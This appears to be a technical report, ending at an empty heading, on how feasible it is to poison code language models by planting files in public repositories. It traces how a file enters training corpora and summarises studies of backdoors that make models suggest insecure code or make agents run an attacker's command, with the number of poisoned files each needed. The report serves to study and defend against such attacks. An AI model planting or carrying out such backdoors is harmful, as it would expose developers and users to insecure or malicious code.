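# Poisoning code models through public repositories: how feasible it is

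## How public code becomes training data, and what poisoning it means

A code language model is trained on large amounts of source code and can complete, write, explain or repair programs. Much of that code comes from public sites, especially GitHub, where anyone can publish with a free account. Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in a training set so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines it broadly, as any adversarial attack during the training stage. An attacker who uses public code doesn't need to break into the developer's systems, because the developer copies the code into the training set. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) describes the barriers to publishing or altering a public repository as minimal, and lists two other methods: contributing bad code to someone else's popular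 project, and distributing an altered copy of a whole dataset.

### Repositories, commits, forks and stars

A repository is a project folder and the record of its changes. Each saved change is a commit, which GitHub's glossary defines as "an individual change to a file (or set of files)". A repository can hold several parallel versions of the project, called branches, one of which is the default branch. A fork is a copy of another user's repository under one's own account.

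A star is a bookmark that a user puts on a repository. Star counts are public, so people, including those who build training sets, treat them as a rough measure of popularity. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), for example, describes a crawl that took only repositories with at least ten stars.

### One file's route into a model

Suppose a student writes a short Python program that computes tide times and publishes it in a repository with no stars and no licence. Such a file is easiest to follow in *The Stack v3*, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, released in 2026. It is the largest open collection of source code, and Hugging Face documents each step of building it.

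The team compiled a list of repositories from two public records, one of GitHub activity and one of archived source code. From each repository, the crawler downloaded only the files on the default branch as of the latest commit, without the history, so it missed anything the student had already overwritten or left on another branch. The crawl finished on August 7, 2025. According to Hugging Face, the crawler skipped forks with fewer than five stars but had no such minimum for original repositories, and the sample rows on the dataset's page include several with zero stars.

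This raw corpus covers 224 million repositories and 43.9 billion file entries. For 28.3 billion entries it holds only a stub, a path without usable contents, because the file was binary, was larger than 5 MB or was in no programming language that the software recognised. None of these conditions applies to a short Python file, so the corpus keeps its contents. The team then checked licences and excluded files under restrictive ones but kept files with no licence, so the tide program stays in.

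Near-deduplication is more likely to remove it. The software groups files whose text overlaps heavily and keeps one from each group, preferring the copy in the repository with the most stars. If the student copied the program from a popular tutorial, a better-known copy will probably be kept instead. Simple quality filters then drop files with very long lines, too few letters or signs of automatic generation. A last pass replaces e-mail addresses, passwords and similar details with placeholders. These steps mostly check the form of a file and hardly check what the program does when run, and Hugging Face warns that the dataset may contain malicious code.

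The finished training set holds about 4.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) from 173 million repositories. It includes 77% of the repositories crawled but only 14% of the bytes, 15.9 terabytes out of 113.7. A repository counts as included even if most of its files were removed, so the 77% figure greatly overstates the chance that a single file is in the training set.

Other teams report different survival rates, which depend heavily on whether they count files before or after removing duplicates. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UltraData-Code*, started from records of about 192 million repositories. Screening left 7.8 billion files from 85 million of them, and cleaning and near-deduplication reduced that to 3.98 billion files. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-Coder* (2025) reports that preprocessing alone cut the volume of raw data by about 98%, after which a scoring model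 removed roughly the worst tenth of the files. The 98% cut does not necessarily reflect a harsher filter, because most files on GitHub are copies. When building the first version of *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) counted 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were distinct.

Pretraining comes next and is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token throughout the corpus, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make its predictions slightly better. The tide program contributes perhaps a few hundred tokens among trillions. The Seed-Coder team turned the pretrained model into an assistant by training it on instructions and answers that other language models had generated and filtered, and then on preferences between better and worse answers. The team also trained a separate version with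 reinforcement learning, which rewards successful reasoning. These later stages are called post-training, and they need not involve the student's file.

They do sometimes use public code, though. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reuses repositories from an existing pretraining corpus in "midtraining", a stage between pretraining and post-training. Tu and colleagues select about 400 billion tokens of algorithmic code for a second, more focused round of pretraining, and have a model rewrite some of those files as programming exercises. A selected file is used in training again, as part of a much smaller set. This does not show whether anything planted in the file would survive rewriting.

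Developers also reuse each other's corpora. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a general English corpus whose code part was built from a March 2023 version of The Stack, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) lists The Stack v2 as one of its two main sources of code. A file collected in one team's crawl can therefore end up in the training data of models whose developers never visited the repository.

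### Poison, triggers and two ways of counting

In this report, a poisoned file is one that somebody wrote or altered so that training on it changes a model in a way they want. A planted repository is a public one that contains poisoned files and whose owner wants developers to collect it as training data.

Suppose a small developer has a training set of 2 million files, 4 billion tokens in all. Somebody publishes 40 files that look like ordinary programs for a fictional database library, Quillbase, except that each leaves encryption switched off, and all 40 end up in the training set. The trained model generally writes sound code, but it tends to leave encryption off when a prompt mentions Quillbase. A learned behaviour like this, which appears only when a particular cue is in the input, is called a backdoor. The cue, here the name Quillbase, is called the trigger.

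To measure how well the backdoor works, a tester gives the model 200 prompts that mention Quillbase. If the model leaves encryption off on 60 of them, the attack success rate is 30%. Unpoisoned models write insecure code too, so the tester has to compare this rate with a clean model's. If a clean model makes the same mistake on 10 of the 200 prompts, the poison accounts for 25 of the 30 percentage points.

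The poison count in this example is 40. The poison rate is 0.002% of files, or 0.001% of tokens if each poisoned file is 1,000 tokens long. If the developer doubles the clean data, both rates halve but the count stays at 40. Much of the argument about feasibility is over whether the count or the rate determines an attack's success. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough for one simple backdoor in both the smallest model, where they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, and the largest, where they made up 0.00016%.

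### Why a fine-tuning rate is not a pretraining rate

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a small, chosen set of examples. Post-training relies on it, and so do researchers who study poisoning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that earlier work on poisoning large language models was limited to the later stages of training because pretraining is expensive. Many published poisoning rates therefore describe small datasets.

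A given number of poisoned files is a much smaller share of a pretraining corpus than of a fine-tuning set. In a fine-tuning set of 5,000 files, 250 poisoned files are 5%. In UltraData-Code, which has 3.98 billion files, they are about six millionths of one percent. Poisoning 5% of that corpus would take 199 million files, too many to plant unnoticed. Poisoning a pretraining corpus therefore looks hopeless if we assume it takes the same percentage as in a fine-tuning experiment, and easy if we assume it takes the same number of files. The second assumption needs its own evidence, because in pretraining the model starts from a different state and sees far more clean code.

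An attacker's access also differs by training stage. Zhang and colleagues describe the post-training data of commercial models as often manually checked and heavily curated, while pretraining sets are too big for anyone to verify, which Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge is true of their own corpus. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but Souly and colleagues note that few people have studied how practical this would be. A planted repository is mainly a route into pretraining, and into midtraining where developers reuse the same code.

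Even two pretraining poisoning rates can be shares of different totals. Zhang and colleagues mostly used 0.1% of all pretraining tokens, or a billion poisoned tokens per trillion. Code is usually only part of the total. In Dolma, it makes up 411 billion of roughly 3.06 trillion tokens, so poisoning 0.1% of the code would poison about 0.013% of the whole dataset.

### Four questions

A judgement of feasibility has to answer four questions in order.

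1. Does the planted file get collected?
2. Is it still there after deduplication and filtering?
3. Do enough such files remain to change the model?
4. Does the change outlast later training?

A crawler can reach a file without its contents entering the training corpus, and The Stack v3 lists billions of such files. Even when poisoned files survive every filter, there may be only a dozen when the attack needs hundreds. The number of survivors is roughly the number planted times the inclusion probability, which is the chance that any one planted file ends up in the final training set. This is only an approximation because similar files tend to be removed together.

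The last step can fail too. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters with four kinds of poison at a rate of 0.1%, then applied a standard post-training recipe. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not work after post-training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since studied pretraining backdoors in AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands themselves.

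Most published experiments start at the third question, because the researchers put the poison straight into the training set. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show whether a crawler would have collected the files or a filter would have removed them. Finding a malicious repository in a real corpus answers those first two questions but not the other two.

### Three aims

The amount of poison an attacker needs depends on the goal. A triggered backdoor, like the Quillbase one, probably needs the least. If the trigger is rare, hardly any clean files contain it, so the training set has few examples that contradict the poisoned ones. One of Zhang and colleagues' backdoors made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger string appeared, and it persisted through post-training at a poison rate of only 0.001%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' output was indistinguishable from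 that of clean models by the measure the study used, so ordinary testing can miss a backdoor altogether.

A general leaning has no trigger. The attacker wants the model to favour some answer whenever a subject comes up, for instance to recommend one software package over its rivals, so the attack affects every user who asks about that subject. Zhang and colleagues call this belief manipulation. They trained models to prefer one brand of printer to another, or to say the wrong one of two rivers was longer, and the effect lasted through post-training when 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned. The poison has to compete with all the clean material on the subject, so a leaning about a heavily used package would probably need far more of it than one about an obscure package.

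Untargeted poisoning is meant to make the model worse at everything. The motive may be defensive. *Train in Vain* (2026), for example, treats poison that leaves the code working as a way to prevent unauthorised use of code datasets. NIST calls untargeted attacks availability poisoning, and notes that the simplest version, mislabelling training examples, may require poisoning a large percentage of the data. That observation comes mostly from classifiers such as spam filters and applies only loosely to language models. Even so, untargeted poisoning of a language model seems likely to need more poison than a targeted attack, because the poison has to outweigh the clean data in general rather than on one narrow point. NIST adds that such damage usually shows up in standard performance measures, so a developer has a fair chance of noticing it before release.

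A gibberish backdoor makes the model break down only when the trigger appears. These backdoors are easy to mistake for overall damage, partly because Zhang and colleagues and Souly and colleagues both call them "denial-of-service" attacks. Although 250 documents can install such a backdoor, that is not evidence that 250 documents could ruin a model for everybody.

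## How many poisoned files the experiments on code models used

Researchers have added about twenty to a few thousand poisoned files to a code model's training set to give it a backdoor, and ten thousand or more to make it worse in general. These experiments used small models and training sets thousands of times smaller than a pretraining corpus, so the counts mean little without the details of each experiment.

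### Hundreds of files in an early autocompleter

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) were the first to show, in *You Autocomplete Me*, that planted files could change what a code completion model suggests. They took the 3,400 most-starred Python repositories from a 2020 archive of GitHub, after dropping very short and very long files, and trained on 2,800 of them. They tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with over 100 million parameters, and Pythia, an older design that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. Each took less than a day to train on a single graphics card.

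The attacker in this experiment wants the model to suggest an insecure option at a moment when the programmer has to choose one. Schuster and colleagues tried three such options:

- ECB, an encryption mode that leaves patterns in the original data visible
- SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol for secure connections
- too few rounds of hashing when a program turns a password into a key

The trigger was the line of code in which a programmer makes that choice, so the attacker does not need to control what the user types.

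Each attack used 800 files containing the insecure option. Most attacks added one or two sets of 800 files showing the secure option or other uses of the same software library, which kept the backdoor narrow. Each attack therefore used 800 to 2,400 files in total. For the version aimed at all users, the researchers trained a single model on the combined files for all three options, roughly 4,000 files at those set sizes.

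After training, ECB was GPT-2's first suggestion in 100% of the test files, up from 0%. SSLv3 rose from 2.2% to 90.5%, and the weak password setting from 0.6% to 77.4%. Schuster and colleagues summarize the increase in this "top-1" rate as from under 3% to over 40% for several attacks, a lower figure because it also covers weaker results. The same attack was much less effective on Pythia, where SSLv3 reached only about 40% and ECB never became the first suggestion, although it appeared among the top five more often than before.

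The researchers also tried to confine the backdoor to users of one repository. On GPT-2 this took 6,000 files, half with the insecure option and half with the secure one, and it worked less well than the broader attack. The insecure option was the top suggestion in 38% to 50% of files in the chosen repositories, and in 22% to 25% of files elsewhere, where it was not supposed to appear. On ordinary completions, the poisoned GPT-2 models were as accurate as the clean one. Schuster and colleagues call the broader attack "untargeted", but it still has a trigger and does not affect the model's general quality.

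A set of 800 files averaged about 180,000 lines of code. That was small relative to the whole corpus, but only 1.5% of repositories were that large, so a single repository containing all the files would have been conspicuous.

### 160 files among 80,000

The two best-known later studies share a set-up, and their poisoning rate of 0.2% is often quoted as if it applied to code poisoning in general. In *Covertly Poisoning Code-Suggestion Models*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) used the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, a family of open models from Salesforce. This version had already been trained on several programming languages, and they fine-tuned it on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 were poisoned. The clean files came from a collection of 614,901 files in 18,310 GitHub repositories. The 160 poisoned files were 16 near-identical copies of each of ten files.

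The study compares three attacks, which differ in how openly the poisoned files show the insecure code. In Simple, which follows Schuster and colleagues, the insecure code is in the program itself, while in Covert it is in the file's documentation text. In TrojanPuzzle, which is also the study's usual name, no poisoned file contains the complete insecure code. The researchers tried each attack on four common security flaws and tested the model on 40 unseen prompts per flaw. They counted a success if at least one of the model's first ten suggestions contained the intended flaw.

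With ten suggestions per prompt, the attack success rate averaged 41.88% for Simple, 41.25% for Covert and 20.42% for TrojanPuzzle across the four flaws and three passes through the training set. With 50 suggestions, the rates rose to 56.88%, 54.58% and 38.54%.

This measure is generous because one flawed suggestion in ten is enough, and the researchers reported the best result from three settings of temperature, which controls how varied the model's output is. A programmer who sees a single suggestion would see the flaw less often. But little of the effect existed before fine-tuning, when the model produced the relevant flaw within ten suggestions on 12.5% of the prompts for one flaw, 2.5% for another and none for the other two, an average of 3.75%.

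Success rates also varied widely around these averages, depending on the flaw. For path traversal, which lets an outsider read files that a program should keep private, success reached about 80%. Cross-site scripting, which lets an outsider insert code into a web page, was much harder. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the insecure code, which occurred seven times in their whole collection, compared with 504 and 87 times for the two easiest flaws. If they are right, 160 files can be enough to make a model favor insecure code it has already learned to some extent, but too few to teach it an unfamiliar pattern.

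More passes over the same poisoned files didn't help much either. In the path-traversal test, Simple's success rate fell from 72.5% after the second pass to 45% after the tenth. The researchers had expected the opposite, since image classifiers fit poisoned data more closely the longer they train. So we can't safely assume that ten passes over 160 poisoned files affect a code model as much as one pass over 1,600.

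In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) also used 160 poisoned files among 80,000, and the same 350-million-parameter CodeGen model, for an attack they named CodeBreaker. Their source collection was larger, with 1,080,606 files from about 24,000 popular repositories. Of the 160 files, 140 contained insecure code and 20 were unaltered examples. They aimed to disguise the insecure code from vulnerability scanners, both in the training files and in the model's output.

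Their main tests used an explicit trigger, a particular comment or import line that had to appear in the prompt. For cross-site scripting with a comment as the trigger, the variant designed to pass conventional scanners produced insecure code on 25 of 40 prompts (178 of 400 suggestions) after one pass and on 18 prompts (123 suggestions) after three. Without the trigger, the same model produced the flaw on one prompt after one pass and on none after three.

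In another test by Yan and colleagues, the attack made programs skip the check that a website is what it claims to be, and its success depended heavily on the trigger. With a distinctive comment as the trigger, the same variant succeeded on 28 to 31 of the 40 prompts. With the line `import requests`, which loads a very popular Python library, it succeeded on only 4 to 11. Yan and colleagues estimate that over 700 clean files in the training set also contained that line, outnumbering the 160 poisoned files by more than four to one. The poison count and poison rate were the same in both tests, but many more clean files contradicted the poison when the trigger was `import requests`.

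### Larger models and more clean code

Both groups repeated the attack on the 2.7-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, nearly eight times the size of the small model, with the same 160 files among 80,000. Aghakhani and colleagues found slightly lower success rates of 35.42% for Simple, 34.58% for Covert and 18.54% for TrojanPuzzle. Yan and colleagues found about the same success as before, with their three variants working on 20, 23 and 16 of the 40 prompts after three passes, compared with 18, 19 and 18 for the small model. Over this range of sizes, a bigger model was neither clearly easier nor clearly harder to poison.

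Better evidence on whether success depends on the number of poisoned files or their share of the training set comes from experiments that added only clean code. Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the training set to 160,000 files, which halved the poison rate to 0.1%. Success fell from 41.88% to 36.25% for Simple, from 41.25% to 34.79% for Covert and from 20.42% to 20.0% for TrojanPuzzle, much smaller drops than we would expect if the rate determined success. For path traversal, they also trained on 240,000 files, a rate of 0.067%, and the best results were 77.5%, 80% and 55%, almost unchanged from 80%, 80% and 55% with 80,000 files.

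Yan and colleagues got more mixed results from the same doubling of the training set. The average number of insecure suggestions fell by about a third for two of their variants and stayed level or rose slightly for the other. They conclude that the effect of a larger training set depends on the kind of code the attacker wants the model to produce.

The path-traversal result is weaker evidence than it seems that only the number of poisoned files matters, because tripling the clean code may have added very few examples that contradicted the poison. In a slice of their collection holding about 246,000 files, Aghakhani and colleagues found only 88 that used the relevant secure function. If the slice they trained on was similar, a set of 80,000 files contained about 29 such files and a set of 240,000 about 86, both fewer than the 160 poisoned files. This scarcity can't fully explain the result.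 By the same estimate, the attack on a function for loading data files had to compete with about 280 clean examples per 80,000 files, and it was still one of the most successful. But the scarcity is a reason not to assume that the poison would have worked equally well with a thousand times as much clean code.

### What has changed since

These results come from old models, GPT-2 and CodeGen, and neither group tested the largest version of CodeGen, which has 16.1 billion parameters. The models completed a line or a function for a programmer who could reject it, whereas current models often write and run whole programs. Researchers have since poisoned pretraining, which Schuster and colleagues could imitate only on a tiny scale, and have begun to study backdoors in agents.

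The early studies also measured success soon after poisoning, without the post-training that a developer would now apply before release. The closest equivalent is fine-pruning, a repair method that removes some little-used parts of the network and then trains the model further on clean code. Aghakhani and colleagues applied it to their path-traversal backdoor with 10,000 clean files. After ten passes, the Simple attack's success rate had dropped from 80% to 55%. When they added ten poisoned files to the clean ones, it dropped only to 65%. Maintaining an existing backdoor seems to take far fewer poisoned files than creating one.

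Earlier experimenters mostly picked the files to poison at random from those that suited the attack. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* that choosing the files carefully lowers the number needed. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, an older model, for narrow tasks. One task was to say whether a piece of C code contains a vulnerability, and the backdoor made the model call vulnerable code safe. With 0.1% of the 21,854 training examples poisoned, about 21 examples, the backdoor worked in 70.7% of cases when the researchers chose the examples and in 60.6% when they drew them at random. An unpoisoned model made the same mistake 56.7% of the time, so poisoning random examples raised the rate by only about 4 percentage points.

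The difference was larger when the task was to repair faulty Java code. With 0.20% of the 46,680 examples poisoned (about 93), the attack succeeded 84.8% of the time with chosen examples and 57.8% with random ones. Random selection reached 97.9% at 0.25%, or about 116 examples. Careful selection therefore needed about two dozen fewer examples, which helps an attacker who is just short of the number needed but not one who is well past it. Lee and colleagues also cite work on image models in which selected poison matched random poison with 47% to 75% as many examples. On this evidence, older counts may overstate what a careful attacker needs by a factor of up to about two.

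### Making a model worse in general takes far more

In experiments, untargeted poisoning has needed much larger doses than the backdoors above. The clearest comparison comes from *CoProtector* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2022), which tested both. It proposed that open-source developers poison their own repositories to deter companies from training on them without permission. A notice in each repository would warn crawlers to stay away, and anyone who ignored it and trained on the code would end up with a worse model.

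Sun and colleagues started with 394,471 Java functions, each paired with a comment describing it, and added poisoned pairs equal to between 0.1% and 100% of that number. Because these percentages are relative to the clean data, half of the enlarged training set is poisoned at "100%" and about 9% of it at "10%".

In code search, a model has to find the function that matches a description. Adding poisoned pairs equal to 10% of the clean data, or some 39,000 pairs, lowered the score for ranking the right function near the top by 1.1% to 7.3%, depending on the kind of poison. Adding as many poisoned pairs as clean ones lowered it by 13.9% to 37.8%. The experiments also tested a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained to write code. With equal amounts of poisoned and clean data, the most effective method lowered its score for overlap with the correct code from 0.193 to 0.147.

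In the same study, a backdoor took much less poisoned data. The researchers wanted developers to be able to prove that a model had trained on their code, so they planted harmless marker words that the model would learn to associate with each other. Adding just 0.1%, about 394 pairs, let them detect the association in all three models they tested. A modest drop in quality took a hundred times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates how easy a backdoor is, because detection only required a statistically significant difference over as many as 500 queries, which is easier to achieve than making a model reliably write insecure code.

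More recent work has made untargeted poisoning more efficient, but it still needs far more poisoned files than a backdoor does. *Train in Vain* introduced FunPoison, a method that adds code fragments that leave a program working as before. The researchers poisoned part of a set of 100,000 Java functions and used the set to fine-tune DeepSeek-Coder, an open code model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model solved 31% of a set of programming tasks at the first attempt before fine-tuning, and 38% after fine-tuning on clean data. With 10% of the functions poisoned, it solved only 20%, fewer than before fine-tuning. CodeLlama, a model with 7 billion parameters, solved 23% with the same proportion poisoned, compared with 31% after clean fine-tuning.

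These tests used poisoning rates as low as 1%, or 1,000 functions, but the clear effect appeared at 10%, or 10,000 functions. The kind of poison also mattered. Three of CoProtector's four methods had a noticeable effect in the same tests only when every function was poisoned, and the fourth never had a significant one. When the researchers placed FunPoison's fragments in a different position in the program, poisoning 10% of the functions did no harm. *Train in Vain* leaves open whether the method would work on a model pretrained from scratch.

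### The same rate in a much larger corpus

In the CodeGen attacks, a poison rate of 0.2% meant 160 files, which one person could publish in an afternoon. In a corpus of 300 million files, the same rate means 600,000. The table applies the same conversion to the other experiments.

| Experiment | Training set | Poisoned items | Poison rate | Same rate in 300 million files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghakhani and colleagues; Yan and colleagues | 80,000 files | 160 | 0.2% | 600,000 |
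| The same, with twice the files | 160,000 files | 160 | 0.1% | 300,000 |
| Aghakhani and colleagues, path traversal only | 240,000 files | 160 | 0.067% | 200,000 |
| Lee and colleagues, finding vulnerabilities | 21,854 examples | about 21 | 0.1% | 300,000 |
| Lee and colleagues, code repair | 46,680 examples | about 93 | 0.2% | 600,000 |
| Sun and colleagues, general damage | 394,471 pairs | about 39,447 added | 10% of the clean data | 30 million |
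| *Train in Vain*, general damage | 100,000 functions | 10,000 | 10% | 30 million |

In the first three rows, the right-hand column falls from 600,000 to 200,000 only because the researchers added clean files to the same 160 poisoned ones. The path traversal attack worked about equally well at all three set sizes, so applying the poisoning rate from the smallest set to the largest would have overstated the number of poisoned files needed by a factor of three.

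The experiments don't establish that 160 files would be enough in a corpus of 300 million. They tripled the amount of clean data, while going from 80,000 files to 300 million is a 3,750-fold increase. Three differences between the experiments and a corpus of that size could matter.

One difference is how often the model trains on a poisoned file. In the CodeGen experiments, one file in every 500 was poisoned, and the model went through the dataset up to three times. If 160 poisoned files were scattered evenly through 300 million, the model would process nearly 1.9 million files between one and the next. The effect of the first might fade before the model reached the second.

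Another difference is that CodeGen could already program before it was trained on the poisoned files, and it had seen some of the insecure functions. A model in pretraining is still learning the language, and may see many of the poisoned files before it can learn much from them. It is unclear whether this makes poisoning easier or harder. A model early in pretraining might be easier to influence, but it also has far more training left in which to forget the poisoned examples.

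Finally, a larger corpus usually contains more clean examples of the situation the attacker targets. In Yan and colleagues' `import requests` test, around 700 such files were enough to blunt the attack. At the same rate, a corpus of 300 million files would contain more than 2.6 million of them. A rare trigger avoids this competition, so the idea that a fixed number of poisoned files is enough as the corpus grows is most plausible for rare triggers and least plausible for attacks on the everyday use of a popular library.

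## Whether the number needed grows with the model and the corpus

Before 2025, researchers usually described an attack on pretraining by the percentage of the data the attacker controlled, such as the 0.1% of tokens that Zhang and colleagues mostly used. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, large models are the safest, because developers train them on more text. Under the Chinchilla ratio, a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a model with 600 million parameters would train on 12 billion tokens, and an attacker who needed 0.1% would have to supply 12 million. A model with 13 billion parameters would train on 260 billion tokens, and the attacker would have to supply 260 million, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In the 4.9 trillion tokens of The Stack v3, 0.1% would be about 2.9 million files of that length.

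Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data. They cited an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia just before a bulk copy. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data for OLMo, the open model whose training they imitated, so the attacker could reach about 0.27% of the whole. That reasoning depends on a single source that anyone can edit and nearly every developer copies. Public code is spread over millions of repositories, so an attacker who wanted 0.1% of it would have to publish most of that material themselves.

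These experiments couldn't show whether the percentage of poisoned data mattered or only the amount. All the models, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. Separating the two required a test that kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew.

### 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

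In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents needed grows with the model and the corpus. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and corpus. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran each of the 24 set-ups three times, for a total of 72 models.

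The researchers tried to implant the gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had used. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. Nobody tried a number in between, so the threshold for this backdoor is somewhere from 100 to 250.

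The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus of 12 billion tokens and 0.00016% of the largest corpus, which had 260 billion. The rate was almost 22 times lower in the largest corpus, and the attack still worked. If the largest model had needed the same rate as the smallest, the attacker would have had to plant about 5,400 documents.

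Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after processing a similar number of poisoned documents. The documents' effects accumulated even in the largest corpus, where the 250 documents were on average about a billion tokens apart. This is evidence against the concern that a model might forget one poisoned file before it reaches the next.

One possible explanation is that two effects cancel out. More clean text may dilute the poison, while a larger model learns more from each example. Souly and colleagues mostly increased model and corpus size together, so their main comparison can't separate the two effects. Their extra runs at 600 million and 2 billion parameters isolate the effect of corpus size, which varied fourfold while model size stayed fixed. The attack worked about equally well throughout those runs.

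Zhang and colleagues' results agree with this when converted to tokens. Their gibberish backdoor clearly worked when at least 0.001% of the corpus was poisoned (1 million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 poisoned tokens and failed with 168,000. The close agreement may be partly luck, because the two teams wrote their poison differently and Zhang and colleagues measured success only after post-training.

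### Clean data before and after the poison

In further experiments, Souly and colleagues planted the backdoor that switches a model from English to German. To avoid a full pretraining run, they resumed training Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters (unrelated to Microsoft's code completer of the same name). They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. The attack needed somewhat more examples when many of them shared a batch, perhaps because the model makes only one update per batch. Files scattered through a huge corpus would rarely share a batch, so an attacker who plants them would not need the extra examples.

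The Pythia experiments also give some evidence on whether poisoning is easier early or late in pretraining. The researchers took versions of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. At the same learning rate, all three learned the backdoor after about four batches, or some 4,100 examples, so the amount of clean text seen beforehand made no visible difference. But the poisoned examples were numerous and concentrated, so this result is only a rough guide to the effect of a few hundred scattered files.

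In one run, five poisoned batches came shortly before the end of pretraining. During the clean training that followed, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took longer than the last. Immediately after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too. The clean training largely stopped this, which made the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

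Training directly against the planted behaviour worked much better. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model where they had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut its success rate to below 30%. German stands in for harmful answers, which developers do train models to avoid. It represents a subtle coding habit less well, because a developer who doesn't know which library is affected has no reason to write corrective examples for it.

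Fine-tuning is cheap enough that the researchers could vary the clean data a hundredfold. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples it needed barely changed between training sets of 1,000 and 100,000. They summarised the results in a fitted formula:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit similar data, so extending this one to billions of files would be rash.

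The learning rate (the size of each update to the model) affected the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data did. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5 reached 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90. An attacker who plants files in public repositories doesn't know this setting and can't change it.

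### Agents that run a planted command

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor can produce, and Souly and colleagues measured it before any post-training. In October 2026 Hu and colleagues reported on a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make a command-line agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, first fine-tuning it on example answers, then training it on preferences, and finally applying reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

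The study compared two kinds of trigger. The ordinary-string trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type without help from the attacker. The rare-string trigger was a sequence of unusual characters that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads.

The headline results use Pass@32, which counts a test prompt as a success if at least one of the agent's 32 attempts at it contained the attacker's command. This suits an attacker who gets many chances and needs only one success, but it makes weak backdoors look strong. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, Pass@32 would be about 28%, and at 5% it would be about 81%.

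At a poison rate of 0.1%, Pass@32 with the ordinary-string trigger was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The single-attempt success rates were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%. With the rare-string trigger, Pass@32 rose with model size from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5%, and the largest model issued the command in only 1.8% of single attempts. Models trained without poison never issued it.

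All three models trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, about 500,000 documents, so the increase reflects model size. The pattern is clearer in the averages than in individual runs. The researchers trained each model three times, and Pass@32 for the middle-sized model with the ordinary-string trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the poison. The figures above come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. The researchers also tested sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, much like the poison Zhang and colleagues had used. At the same 0.1% rate, this version reached only 3.2% Pass@32 in the largest model with the ordinary-string trigger, and 0.0% with the rare one. Because the two designs differed twenty-ninefold,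 any single "number needed" is hard to defend.

Clean post-training didn't remove the backdoor. After its first stage, fine-tuning on example answers, the largest model issued the command on 92.0% of prompts with the ordinary-string trigger, up from 30.2% before post-training. Hu and colleagues attribute the low initial figure to the test's format, which the model had not yet learned. Testing a pretrained model before it becomes an agent could therefore miss much of the problem.

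### The same backdoor at lower doses

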